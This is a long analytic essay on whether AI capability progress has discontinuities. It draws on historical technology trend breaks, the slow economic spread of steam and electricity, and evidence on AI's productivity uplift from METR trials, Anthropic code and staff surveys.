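For nuclear weapons, the measure is how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of the explosive. Gunpowder scored about 0.5 around the year 800, and the best explosive of 1942 scored 1.85. That is growth of about 0.11% a year. In 1945 the Fat Man bomb scored about 4,500. At the old exponential rate, the gain would have taken

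ln(4,500 ÷ 1.85) ÷ [ln(1.85 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 1,142] ≈ 6,800 years

It took three. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rounds this to 7,000 years and reports that other reasonable trends give more than 3,000 years.

The same bomb looks unremarkable on cost. In 2014 dollars, an additional bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, and the average including development costs was $111,000. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate about $5,600 for the same energy. The comparison is rough because the conventional prices cover only the explosive material, but it doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost. An American plan from 2013 implies about $400 per ton, so nuclear explosives did eventually become much cheaper.

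Superconductors carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. The highest such temperature known rose from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to 35 in 1986, an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 the ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ reached 93 kelvin. That gain of 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years at the old rate but took one, so the record jumped 140 years ahead of the earlier trend.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* also found a slope change, from 0.41 to an average of 5.7 kelvin a year. The record rose by 45 kelvin a year to about 125 kelvin by 1988, but had only just passed 130 by 1993. An analyst who extended the 1986–1988 trend would have expected room-temperature superconductors by about 1992.

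### What base rate the catalogue supports

On average, a trend in the catalogue had a large, robust jump in 0.1% of years, and 1.4% of its new data points were such jumps. Epoch AI's series for reasoning models has 13 records in under two years, so the yearly rate implies a 0.2% chance of at least one large jump in that time, while the rate per record implies 17%. The estimates differ so much because AI records come far more often than the historical ones, some of which stood for centuries. The catalogue gives no reason to prefer one rate over the other.

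The hundred-year threshold is also a poor fit for AI. On the ECI, it would require a jump of 1,400 points, about twenty times the gain since the end of 2021.

Selection further limits how far the base rate generalizes. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump, but people had suggested many of them because they seemed abrupt. If the researchers could have picked from 1,000 reasonable trends and only these twelve had such a jump, the true share would be 1.2%. AI Impacts therefore calls its figures a loose upper bound. The catalogue shows that very large jumps happen, even in well-established trends, but not how often they happen in trends that nobody chose for seeming abrupt.

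Comparisons within the catalogue are more informative, though selection may still affect them. The 16 trends that measured a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because, when people care a lot about a measure, they search hard for improvements and find many small ones. If that is right, benchmarks that developers train hard for should rise fairly smoothly.

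The catalogue's two AI trends fit this idea, but two is very few. Chess program ratings had no jump of ten years or more, and the most striking point was about four years ahead of trend. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the deep learning boom, had an error rate only a few years ahead of a trend based on two years of contest results.

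### Whether hindsight makes everything look smooth

AlexNet redirected a whole field yet barely registers as a discontinuity, so perhaps the method finds continuity too easily. Critics argue that anyone who looks at enough measures will find a smooth one, as with the cost of nuclear explosives. Even an AI that redesigned itself overnight would pass through a series of versions, each only slightly better than the last. If that also counts as continuous, the claim that progress is continuous fits every possible outcome and so predicts nothing.

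Critics add that continuity depends on who is watching. A few specialists may follow a metric for years before it matters to anyone else. European ships grew gradually, but their arrival was sudden for people in Japan or Mexico who had never seen one.

One reply is that these methods do find breaks, even in hindsight. AI Impacts applied the same thresholds to every trend, and ten events passed the strictest test. In an informal survey of 50 technologies picked roughly at random, the researcher classed 12 as probably having big discontinuities and 18 as probably having none. A smooth measure is also useful because forecasters can extrapolate it.

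The reply doesn't justify a measure that an analyst picks after the event. The analyst has to name the measure beforehand and explain why it matters to the people who will use the forecast. For example, a planner in 1940 who tracked only the cost of explosives would have had no warning that a single aircraft could soon destroy a city.

### Steam and the electric motor

A jump in what a machine can do may not raise output for decades. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) uses growth accounting, which splits economic growth into the contributions of different causes, and finds that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830. Its effect peaked about a hundred years after James Watt improved the engine in the 1760s, once high-pressure engines had spread after 1850.

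The IMF (2025), in a summary of this work, explains that the industries using steam at first made up only a small part of the economy. If they produced 2% of output and their productivity grew by an extra 5% a year, national productivity growth would rise by 0.1 percentage points. Steam also required workers to move into factories, which took time.

Electricity was faster but still slow. Usable light bulbs appeared in 1879, and Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York soon afterwards. Electric motors were driving factory machinery by about 1883, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. Their share of the power that drove machines in American factories then grew as follows:

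| Year | Electric motors' share |
|---|---|
| 1899 | Just under 5% |
| About 1920 | 50% |
| 1929 | 78% |

The first two figures come from David (1990), *The Dynamo & the Computer*, and the last from Devine (1983). In log-odds, the share rose by 0.14 a year both before and after 1920. Three rough figures are weak evidence, but they fit a single S-curve with no break in adoption.

In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) found that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated markedly after the First World War, in 13 of 14 major industry groups. They attribute this to a new kind of factory designed around electric power, which saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour.

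In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried the power to each machine. The machines had to be close to the engine, so owners stacked them on several floors, as the History News Network describes. The belts all ran at the same speed. An owner who replaced the engine with one big electric motor kept all these constraints and gained little.

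The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Workers could then run one machine without turning the whole shaft, and owners could build on a single floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But these changes required a new building, new wiring and new routines, so an owner whose steam plant still worked had good reason to wait until it wore out.

David pointed out that 1990 was as long after the first microprocessors as 1900 was after the first power stations. An observer in either year would have found little evidence of a productivity revolution. The comparison correctly implied that productivity gains from computers were still to come, but it was a poor guide to their date. Electricity's productivity boom came about forty years after the first power stations. The same delay would have put the computer boom at around 2010, but American productivity growth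 sped up in the mid-1990s.

Crafts also compared steam, electricity and computers in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* and found that computers had already contributed a relatively large amount to growth before 1995. He suggested that the real puzzle was why economists had expected more so soon.

### What people said at the time

**Powered flight.** In October 1903, after a rival's machine crashed, a New York Times editorial guessed that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers flew ten weeks later. Their longest flight that day lasted 59 seconds, but by October 1905 they could fly 24 miles. In January 1906 Scientific American still doubted them, partly because it assumed reporters would have found the story. The magazine then wrote to witnesses, whose answers changed its view that spring. Many European experts remained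 unconvinced until Wilbur Wright flew in public in France in August 1908, almost five years after the first flight.

The brothers had made doubt easier by keeping their design secret and not flying between late 1905 and 1908. A chart of speed records wouldn't have helped, because it couldn't show that controlled, powered flight had become possible in 1903. The first aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-setting ocean liner in 1909. In the catalogue's airspeed data, the only jump of more than ten years came in 1956.

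Physicists missed nuclear fission for more than four years. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought it had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have split instead, but nobody followed up. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in their uranium samples. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split.

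Physicists then recognized fission within weeks. Hahn and Strassmann published in early January 1939, Niels Bohr discussed the result at a conference in Washington later that month, and several American laboratories confirmed it within days. In August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Specialists agreed on the discovery much sooner than on its consequences, and Bohr doubted that anyone could produce enough of the right kind of uranium for a weapon.

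**High-temperature superconductors.** Many physicists thought theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported a ceramic that might exceed this limit, cautiously putting "possible" in their paper's title. A group in Tokyo confirmed the finding by the end of the year, and the record temperature rose to 93 kelvin in early 1987. That March, about 2,000 physicists attended a meeting in New York that ran through most of the night. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize in October.

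The physicists were right about the break, but the wider predictions were too optimistic. The new materials worked in liquid nitrogen, which is far cheaper than the liquid helium that earlier ones needed, and magazines wrote of floating trains and power lines that lose no energy. But the record temperature measured only one obstacle to wider use. The ceramics were also brittle, hard to make into wire and poor at carrying large currents in a magnetic field. Decades later, most hospital MRI scanners still used the older metal superconductors.

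**Cold fusion.** On 23 March 1989, two chemists at the University of Utah, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion in a flask at room temperature. Other laboratories soon reported supporting results. Georgia Tech reported detecting neutrons, then withdrew the claim within days because its detector had responded to heat. By early May, when physicists met in Baltimore, several well-equipped groups had tried the experiment and found nothing.

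The Utah team's fusion claim could be checked from the first day by counting neutrons. Ordinary fusion of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, releases roughly a trillion neutrons a second for every watt of heat. Anyone standing beside a flask producing the reported heat this way would have received a fatal dose of radiation within hours. The team reported millions of times fewer neutrons, so either they had found a new kind of fusion or their heat measurements were wrong.

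Investors around 2000 were right that the internet would transform commerce, but they expected it too soon. Technology shares on the Nasdaq exchange peaked in March 2000, lost more than three-quarters of their value by October 2002 and did not regain that peak until 2015. Online shopping made up about 1% of American retail sales in 2000 and about 16% in the mid-2020s.

An outdated growth rate for internet traffic encouraged the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. In 1998 a US government report repeated the claim that traffic was doubling every hundred days, which is nearly 13-fold growth a year. Traffic had grown almost that fast in 1995 and 1996, but the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman estimated from network data that it had since returned to doubling about once a year. Over four years, the first rate would produce about 25,000-fold growth and the second 16-fold.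 Telecoms companies missed the slowdown and laid far more cable than they could use, and several went bankrupt.

### Evidence that separated the cases early

| | Many experts believed in a break | Most experts doubted or ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| **The break was real** | Fission (1939); superconductors (1987), with overestimated effects; the internet (around 2000), with mistimed effects | Powered flight (1903 to 1908); fission (1934 to 1938) |
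| **There was no break** | Cold fusion, for a few weeks in 1989 | Cold fusion, from May 1989; many forgotten claims |

We can't work out from this table how often experts are right. People remember the Wright brothers because the doubters were wrong, but few record the thousands of false claims that experts rightly ignored, so the bottom-right cell should be much fuller than it is. The cases are more useful for comparing the evidence available at the time.

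Independent replication was the fastest test of the claims for fission and cold fusion. Both experiments were cheap enough for many laboratories to try at once. Physicists who looked for fission found large, unmistakable electrical pulses, while the evidence for cold fusion grew weaker as the instruments improved. Early confirmations alone were weak evidence, since cold fusion had some too. Outsiders couldn't repeat the early airplane flights, so the next best evidence was the testimony of people who had watched them.

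A real break should also have other effects that can be checked. Physicists could calculate the energy of fission from the known masses of atoms, and their measurements agreed. The lack of the expected neutrons counted against cold fusion before anyone had finished a replication. Evaluators can test a surprising AI score the same way, by asking what else should have changed if it is real. For example, a model that has become much better at programming should also do better on new private tasks, not only on a published benchmark.

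Experts sometimes had a way to see a jump coming. Grace notes that aircraft had been getting faster for years before 1919 but couldn't yet cross the Atlantic. Once they had enough range, the earlier progress in speed appeared in the transatlantic speed record all at once. The same thing happened with missiles in 1957, because a ballistic missile can reach another continent only if it travels extremely fast. Someone who tracked the range and speed of rockets separately could have forecast the jump.

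None of this evidence settled how large the practical effects would be. For superconductors, people needed to know how much the wire would cost and how much current it could carry. For the internet, they needed up-to-date traffic figures and the share of sales that had already moved online. Replication can establish a break within weeks, but it is little help in predicting how soon factories or shops will change.

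### Capability and diffusion

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the history of electricity to AI. They expect its economic and social effects to be profound but to take decades, because better methods, useful products and widespread adoption each have their own speed limits. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan gives a way of measuring each stage:

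| Stage | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| New methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Experiments on uplift (how much more people get done with AI) |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps | Surveys |
| Adaptation by organisations and society | Highly personalised products | Economic indicators |

A jump in one measure may not show up in another for years. Strong AI benchmark scores and flat productivity figures can therefore both be accurate, just as the electric motor worked well in 1900 but had not yet raised measured productivity.

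Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but availability doesn't show how much they use it or for what. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that almost a year after reasoning models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

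The guide also explains why AI adoption feels sudden. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to save up for a computer, and by the time they bought one they had often practised at work or at a friend's house. With AI, everyone gets access on the day of release and has to decide at once whether to use it, so the pressure to decide can rise sharply even if use rises slowly.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that this argument focuses on the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. Doctors can open a chatbot without waiting the years a hospital may take to approve a prediction tool. One study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Factory owners in 1900 had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electricity, but a general-purpose assistant can fit into existing work much as a junior colleague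 would.

Like other user counts, the 76% doesn't show how much doctors rely on AI. The reply's argument is stronger for AI companies. They write software, know the models well, face little regulation and can use a new model the day they finish it without anyone's permission. If that model speeds up their research, the next one arrives sooner, regardless of how quickly hospitals and factories adopt AI. AI Futures Project expects this loop to produce systems capable enough to overcome many of the remaining barriers to adoption.

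Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many barriers lie outside the technology. A drug trial takes time no matter how clever its designer is, and better AI can't by itself change a law or rebuild a power grid. But they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

The history of steam and electricity supports the view that AI will change the wider economy slowly, because most firms still have to reorganise. It is a weaker guide to AI research, because electric motors did little to help design better electric motors. If AI does speed up AI research, the effect should show up first in the pace of new models and in experiments inside the labs, years before it appears in productivity statistics.

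## What practitioners report

If AI is speeding up AI research, the programmers and researchers who use it should notice before any published statistic shows it. But of all the evidence for a break in progress, their reports are the hardest to check. A 2025 METR trial found that experienced programmers could be wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower.

### The case for and against testimony

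Someone has to notice a new ability before anyone can write a benchmark for it. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a user at the software company Cognition describes leaving Claude Fable 5 to work overnight and finding it still making progress eight hours later. A benchmark of short tasks would not have shown this. AI company staff also see new models early. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, thinks Anthropic probably had Claude Opus 4.6 by the last quarter of 2025, before its public release in early 2026.

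But Anthropic published the Cognition story on its own website, which is unlikely to feature disappointed customers. Executives have a commercial interest too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that some of the strongest engineers he had met were "now handing over almost all their coding to AI". Even if that is accurate, it doesn't show how much more those engineers get done.

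Selection bias distorts practitioners' reports even when the writers have nothing to sell. Suppose a new model transforms the work of 100 programmers out of 1,000. If half of those 100 write about it, but only 1% of the other 900 do, readers will see 50 posts saying that the model transformed the writer's work and 9 saying that it didn't.

Novelty has a similar effect. Manrubia (2025) wrote at the end of that year, in *Back to the starting line*, that AI had sent every programmer back to the start. He also recalled being astonished by ChatGPT in 2022 and by the boost to his productivity in 2023. Three such moments in four years could reflect three discontinuities in capability, or steady progress that surprised him each time.

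People are also poor at measuring their own work. In *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, the host, McKenzie, points out that programmers often feel most productive when concentrating deeply, which is also when they lose track of time.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025.

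| | Change in time per task when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%.

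The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, and their forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI. Becker told McKenzie that the trial was too small to show that people are always too optimistic, but that it did show their reports to be unreliable.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left the AI little to add. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings, such as new projects or unfamiliar code, and expected the result to change with better models.

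### Why the follow-up became hard to run

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) gave these results:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

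METR considers the late-2025 figures unreliable and probably too pessimistic about AI. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only 2 with AI.

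Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer keeps three of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 14%.

Timing the work had also become harder, because developers often did something else while an agent was running and couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks on which the trial didn't allow AI.

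*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for larger effects in the same data. The average speed-up was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Including the missing tasks would therefore probably have raised the average, though nothing in the data comes close to a doubling of speed.

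METR now believes that AI was speeding these developers up by early 2026, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the acceleration "material" without giving a figure. The refusals to work without AI are also evidence of a speedup, because people gave up paid work over it. But they may value AI for making work easier rather than faster. One developer compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

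### The winter of 2025–2026

While that trial was running, many programmers began to say that their profession had changed within weeks. The best-known was Andrej Karpathy, formerly head of AI at Tesla. In late December he posted that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" (Ramblings of Software Craftsman, *Karpathy*, 2026). In January he said that coding agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" the month before (The Decoder). In February, Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

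Karpathy had been sceptical of agents as recently as October, so his testimony is more informative than an enthusiast's. But the date he gave for the change is less certain than it sounds, because his December post was about tools that had appeared "over the last ~year", and he singled out December only afterwards. Ronacher (2025), another programmer, wrote on 22 December that he had already switched in June to using the agent Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off". Manrubia was responding to Karpathy's post, so his agreement is not independent evidence.

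Later data support part of what they said:

| Measure | Around the turn of the year |
|---|---|
| Records on the ECI | Epoch AI fits one straight line from September 2024 to mid-2026 |
| TasteVal, computing time saved | Break at GPT-5.2, released on 11 December |
| TasteVal, quality of the final result | No significant break |
| Code merged per Anthropic contributor | From 2.5 to 5.8 times the 2021–2024 level in one quarter |
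| Anthropic's revenue | Quarterly growth rose from 48% to 132% |

The measures of use jumped, while the measures of capability gave mixed results. This could happen even if capability were growing at its usual rate, provided programmers delegate a task only when the model is likely enough to succeed. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, has a 50% time horizon of roughly 5 hours. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, a model with that horizon succeeds on 80% of tasks that take people 75 minutes. Opus 4.6, released in February, has a horizon of roughly 12 hours, which corresponds to 80% success on three-hour tasks. Programmers who require at least an 80% chance of success, and whose tasks mostly take about two hours, would go from delegating almost nothing to delegating almost everything.

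The threshold also explains why Ronacher and Karpathy gave different dates. People with shorter tasks, or more patience with failures, would have crossed it earlier. Karpathy was right that something important had changed in programming, but his experience could not show that AI as a whole had begun to improve faster. METR's November 2026 assessment provides some evidence that Anthropic's models did, as it found them improving about twice as fast as before late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR thought that help from AI was probably not the main cause of the speedup at first.

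### From personal uplift to faster progress

A programmer who writes code ten times as fast speeds up their research by less than ten times, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding used to take half of a 40-hour week, and planning, reading and meetings took the rest. The same work now takes 22 hours, 2 for coding and 20 for everything else, so the programmer can do about 1.8 times as much. Even if coding took no time at all, they could do only twice as much of the same mix of work.

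A team may gain less from AI tools than its individual members do. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all, using data on 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30%. The number of tasks and projects that firms completed did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The predicted length of a task stayed the same, so firms had not simply moved to bigger tasks. The bottleneck was code review, which took longer and resulted in more work being sent back for revision.

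AI research also needs computing power to run experiments and train models. Kwa cites a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is the growth in effective labour since some starting date, and C is the growth in computing power. If a company's computing power stays the same, C is 1 and the formula gives:

| Personal uplift (L) | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
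| 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 |
| 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 |

The programmer who codes ten times as fast has an uplift of 1.8. If everyone at the company had the same uplift, progress would be only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponents are rough guesses, but as long as computing power matters at all, the pace of progress rises by less than personal uplift does.

The formula also shows how the effect of growth in computing power could be mistaken for the effect of AI. Kwa says that computing power is tripling every year, which would multiply the right-hand side by 1.6. But computing power also grew quickly in earlier years, when the measured trend was fairly steady, perhaps because improvements were becoming harder to find. Growth in computing power would therefore be a reason to expect a break in the trend only if it exceeded the earlier rate.

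### Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. (To merge code is to add it to the shared version of a program.) In July, Kwa argued that this implied a personal uplift of more than 2. His simplest model is

U = M^β

Here U is the uplift, M is the growth in code and β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of what colleagues found reasonable, and assumes that AI helps with nothing except code. For M = 8, the uplift is √8, or 2.8. These are the results for all three quarters with published figures, with computing power held constant:

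| Quarter | Merged code (M) | Personal uplift (U) | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Kwa argues that if extra code is of little use without more ideas and experiments, researchers would spend less time coding. If code and other work complement each other strongly, researchers now spend only 17% of their time on code and must write it 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. This leaves them far more time for other work, and the uplift is still 2.75. If code can largely replace other work, they spend 95% of their time on code and write it only 4.2 times as fast, which gives an uplift of 3.1. If other work were a strict bottleneck, sensible researchers would never have written more than twice as much code.

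The argument depends on each line being worth as much as before, and on people dividing their time sensibly. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks. If AI nearly doubles the number of lines and speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. People may also write code that hardly matters. METR staff, for example, have used AI to build a tool that draws a project's tasks and their dependencies.

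Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Nate Rush, a co-author of the 2025 trial, thought AI might use 1.5 times as many lines and that about half the code might have very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code, which would imply an uplift of 1.6. Other critics note that much of the new code may be for products rather than research, and that staff may write more of it because the company watches and publicises the total.

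Chen and Stratton's results are another reason for caution. If β is one half, Kwa's formula implies that 30% more code yields 14% more output, which is slightly more than is consistent with their data.

Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the growth from 2.5 to 8, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when the figure was 2.5. If the same share of code is padding in every quarter, the growth rate is correct even though the level is too high. This answers the objection about verbosity well, but it works less well for code of little value, which probably becomes more common as code gets easier to produce.

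Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, which Greenblatt's formula converts to a pace of about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's November assessment to derive the same figure for the effect of AI at Anthropic. The match may be partly luck, because both estimates have wide ranges and they refer to different months.

### Problems with staff surveys

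AI companies also ask their own staff how much AI helps. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. The mean is so far above the median that a few people must have given very high answers. Hjalmar Wijk, a co-author of METR's first paper on time horizons, suspected that the figures were inflated.

In Anthropic's next survey, the main question to 16 employees was instead whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on the survey answers to conclude that the model could not automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems in how Anthropic had asked that question.

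The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at zero, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people write in a percentage.

The sample was also small. If all 16 people in a random sample say no, up to 17% of the whole staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence. Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but noted that people may feel less free to give a worrying answer in conversation. One of the five never directly answered the question again, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

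METR also criticised the survey's framing. Anthropic told staff in the introduction that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold, and the table with the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could have encouraged low answers. Although high estimates of a model's abilities help a company sell it, low estimates help the company show that it is safe.

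METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because outsiders had by then used Opus 4.6 for months with no credible reports that it had automated research. Anthropic's later poll on Claude Mythos Preview had about 130 respondents, but a larger sample doesn't correct for leading questions or inaccurate self-assessment.

### Delay and error compared with the statistics

Karpathy and Manrubia described the December 2025 change before the month ended. Statistical analyses took much longer. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, and the current version of their paper came out in August. Epoch AI dated the 2024 acceleration about twenty months after it began.

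| Evidence | Typical delay | Why it may show a false break | Why it may miss a real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers' posts | Days or weeks | Novelty, selection, imitation | Sceptics stop trying new tools |
| Staff surveys | Weeks | Poor self-measurement | Leading questions, coarse answers |
| Randomised trials | Months | Few participants | The keenest users refuse to take part |
| Benchmark trends | Months to over a year | Lucky scores, changed tests | Few models, saturated tests |
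| National productivity | Years | Recessions, revisions | Slow adoption, noisy data |

Posts claiming a revolution are weak evidence by themselves because they appear so often. Suppose people write them after 90% of real breaks but also in 60% of quiet periods. Seeing such posts would then raise the probability of a break only from 5% to 7%. If a prominent sceptic changes sides after 30% of real breaks and in 5% of quiet periods, seeing that change would raise the probability from 5% to 24%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why one sceptic's change of mind can be stronger evidence than many enthusiastic posts. Even experts' claims need checking, as the chemists who announced cold fusion showed.

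Testimony can still complement statistics. When many practitioners report a change in a particular ability, evaluators can test that ability without waiting for the next benchmark.

### How to get better testimony

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much longer the same tasks would take without AI (speed) and, separately, how much more useful their work had become (value). The two can differ because people use AI for things that would not otherwise have been worth doing, such as an interactive dashboard for a minor project. The median answer was 3x for speed but between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording. A company that changed its survey question from one year to the next could therefore see a jump in its results that came only from the change in question.

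Respondents put their value uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. Developers in METR's first trial, working at about the earlier date, believed they were 1.25 times as fast when they were slower. The two groups differ, but the survey's 2025 figure is much closer to the trial developers' own estimate than to METR's measurement. If respondents' estimates were off by the same proportion in both years, the rise is more reliable than either figure.

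METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. METR recommends that future surveys prioritize managers or productivity researchers over the people doing the work. It also proposes taking AI away from some respondents for a month. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep using AI, and a real chance of losing access would test such answers.

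Dated predictions make vague impressions testable. The same respondents forecast a value uplift of 2.5 by March 2027, and METR hopes to question them again. More specific forecasts would be better. For example, before a model comes out, a team could list twenty tasks from its backlog and write down which ones it expects the model to complete unaided. The developers' forecasts in the 2025 trial were valuable because METR had them in writing before the work began.

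Studies that compare two AI models avoid the problem that ruined the follow-up trial, because nobody has to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months later. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Finding a discontinuity requires this kind of measurement of the gain from one model to the next. But the study used a single task with a clear numerical goal, and the gain might be smaller on other work.

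Ordinary work is a harder test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

Evaluators can also check specific claims. METR examined seven survey responses that reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both respondents had overstated the gain.

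Records of work depend less on memory than self-reports do. In a February note, METR (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts of seven employees using Claude Code. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and the estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures cover only tasks that people chose to give the agent, so they overstate the effect on a whole week's work.

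Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor merged work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours, or three ordinary working days, without AI. So some very large gains are real, but most contributors' days don't reach that level.

An accurate claim can also mean less than it seems to. When people debated whether AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, one guess, in a Redwood Research post, was that even this would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. A reader objected that good teams review what they merge, so this explanation would require the quality of merged code to have fallen a lot. Anthropic could help settle this by having reviewers rate random samples of merged code from before and after the shift to AI-written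 code, without telling them the dates.

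## A worked case: Claude Mythos Preview and the months after it

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. It gave access only to partners who maintain important software, for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model, describes "a striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

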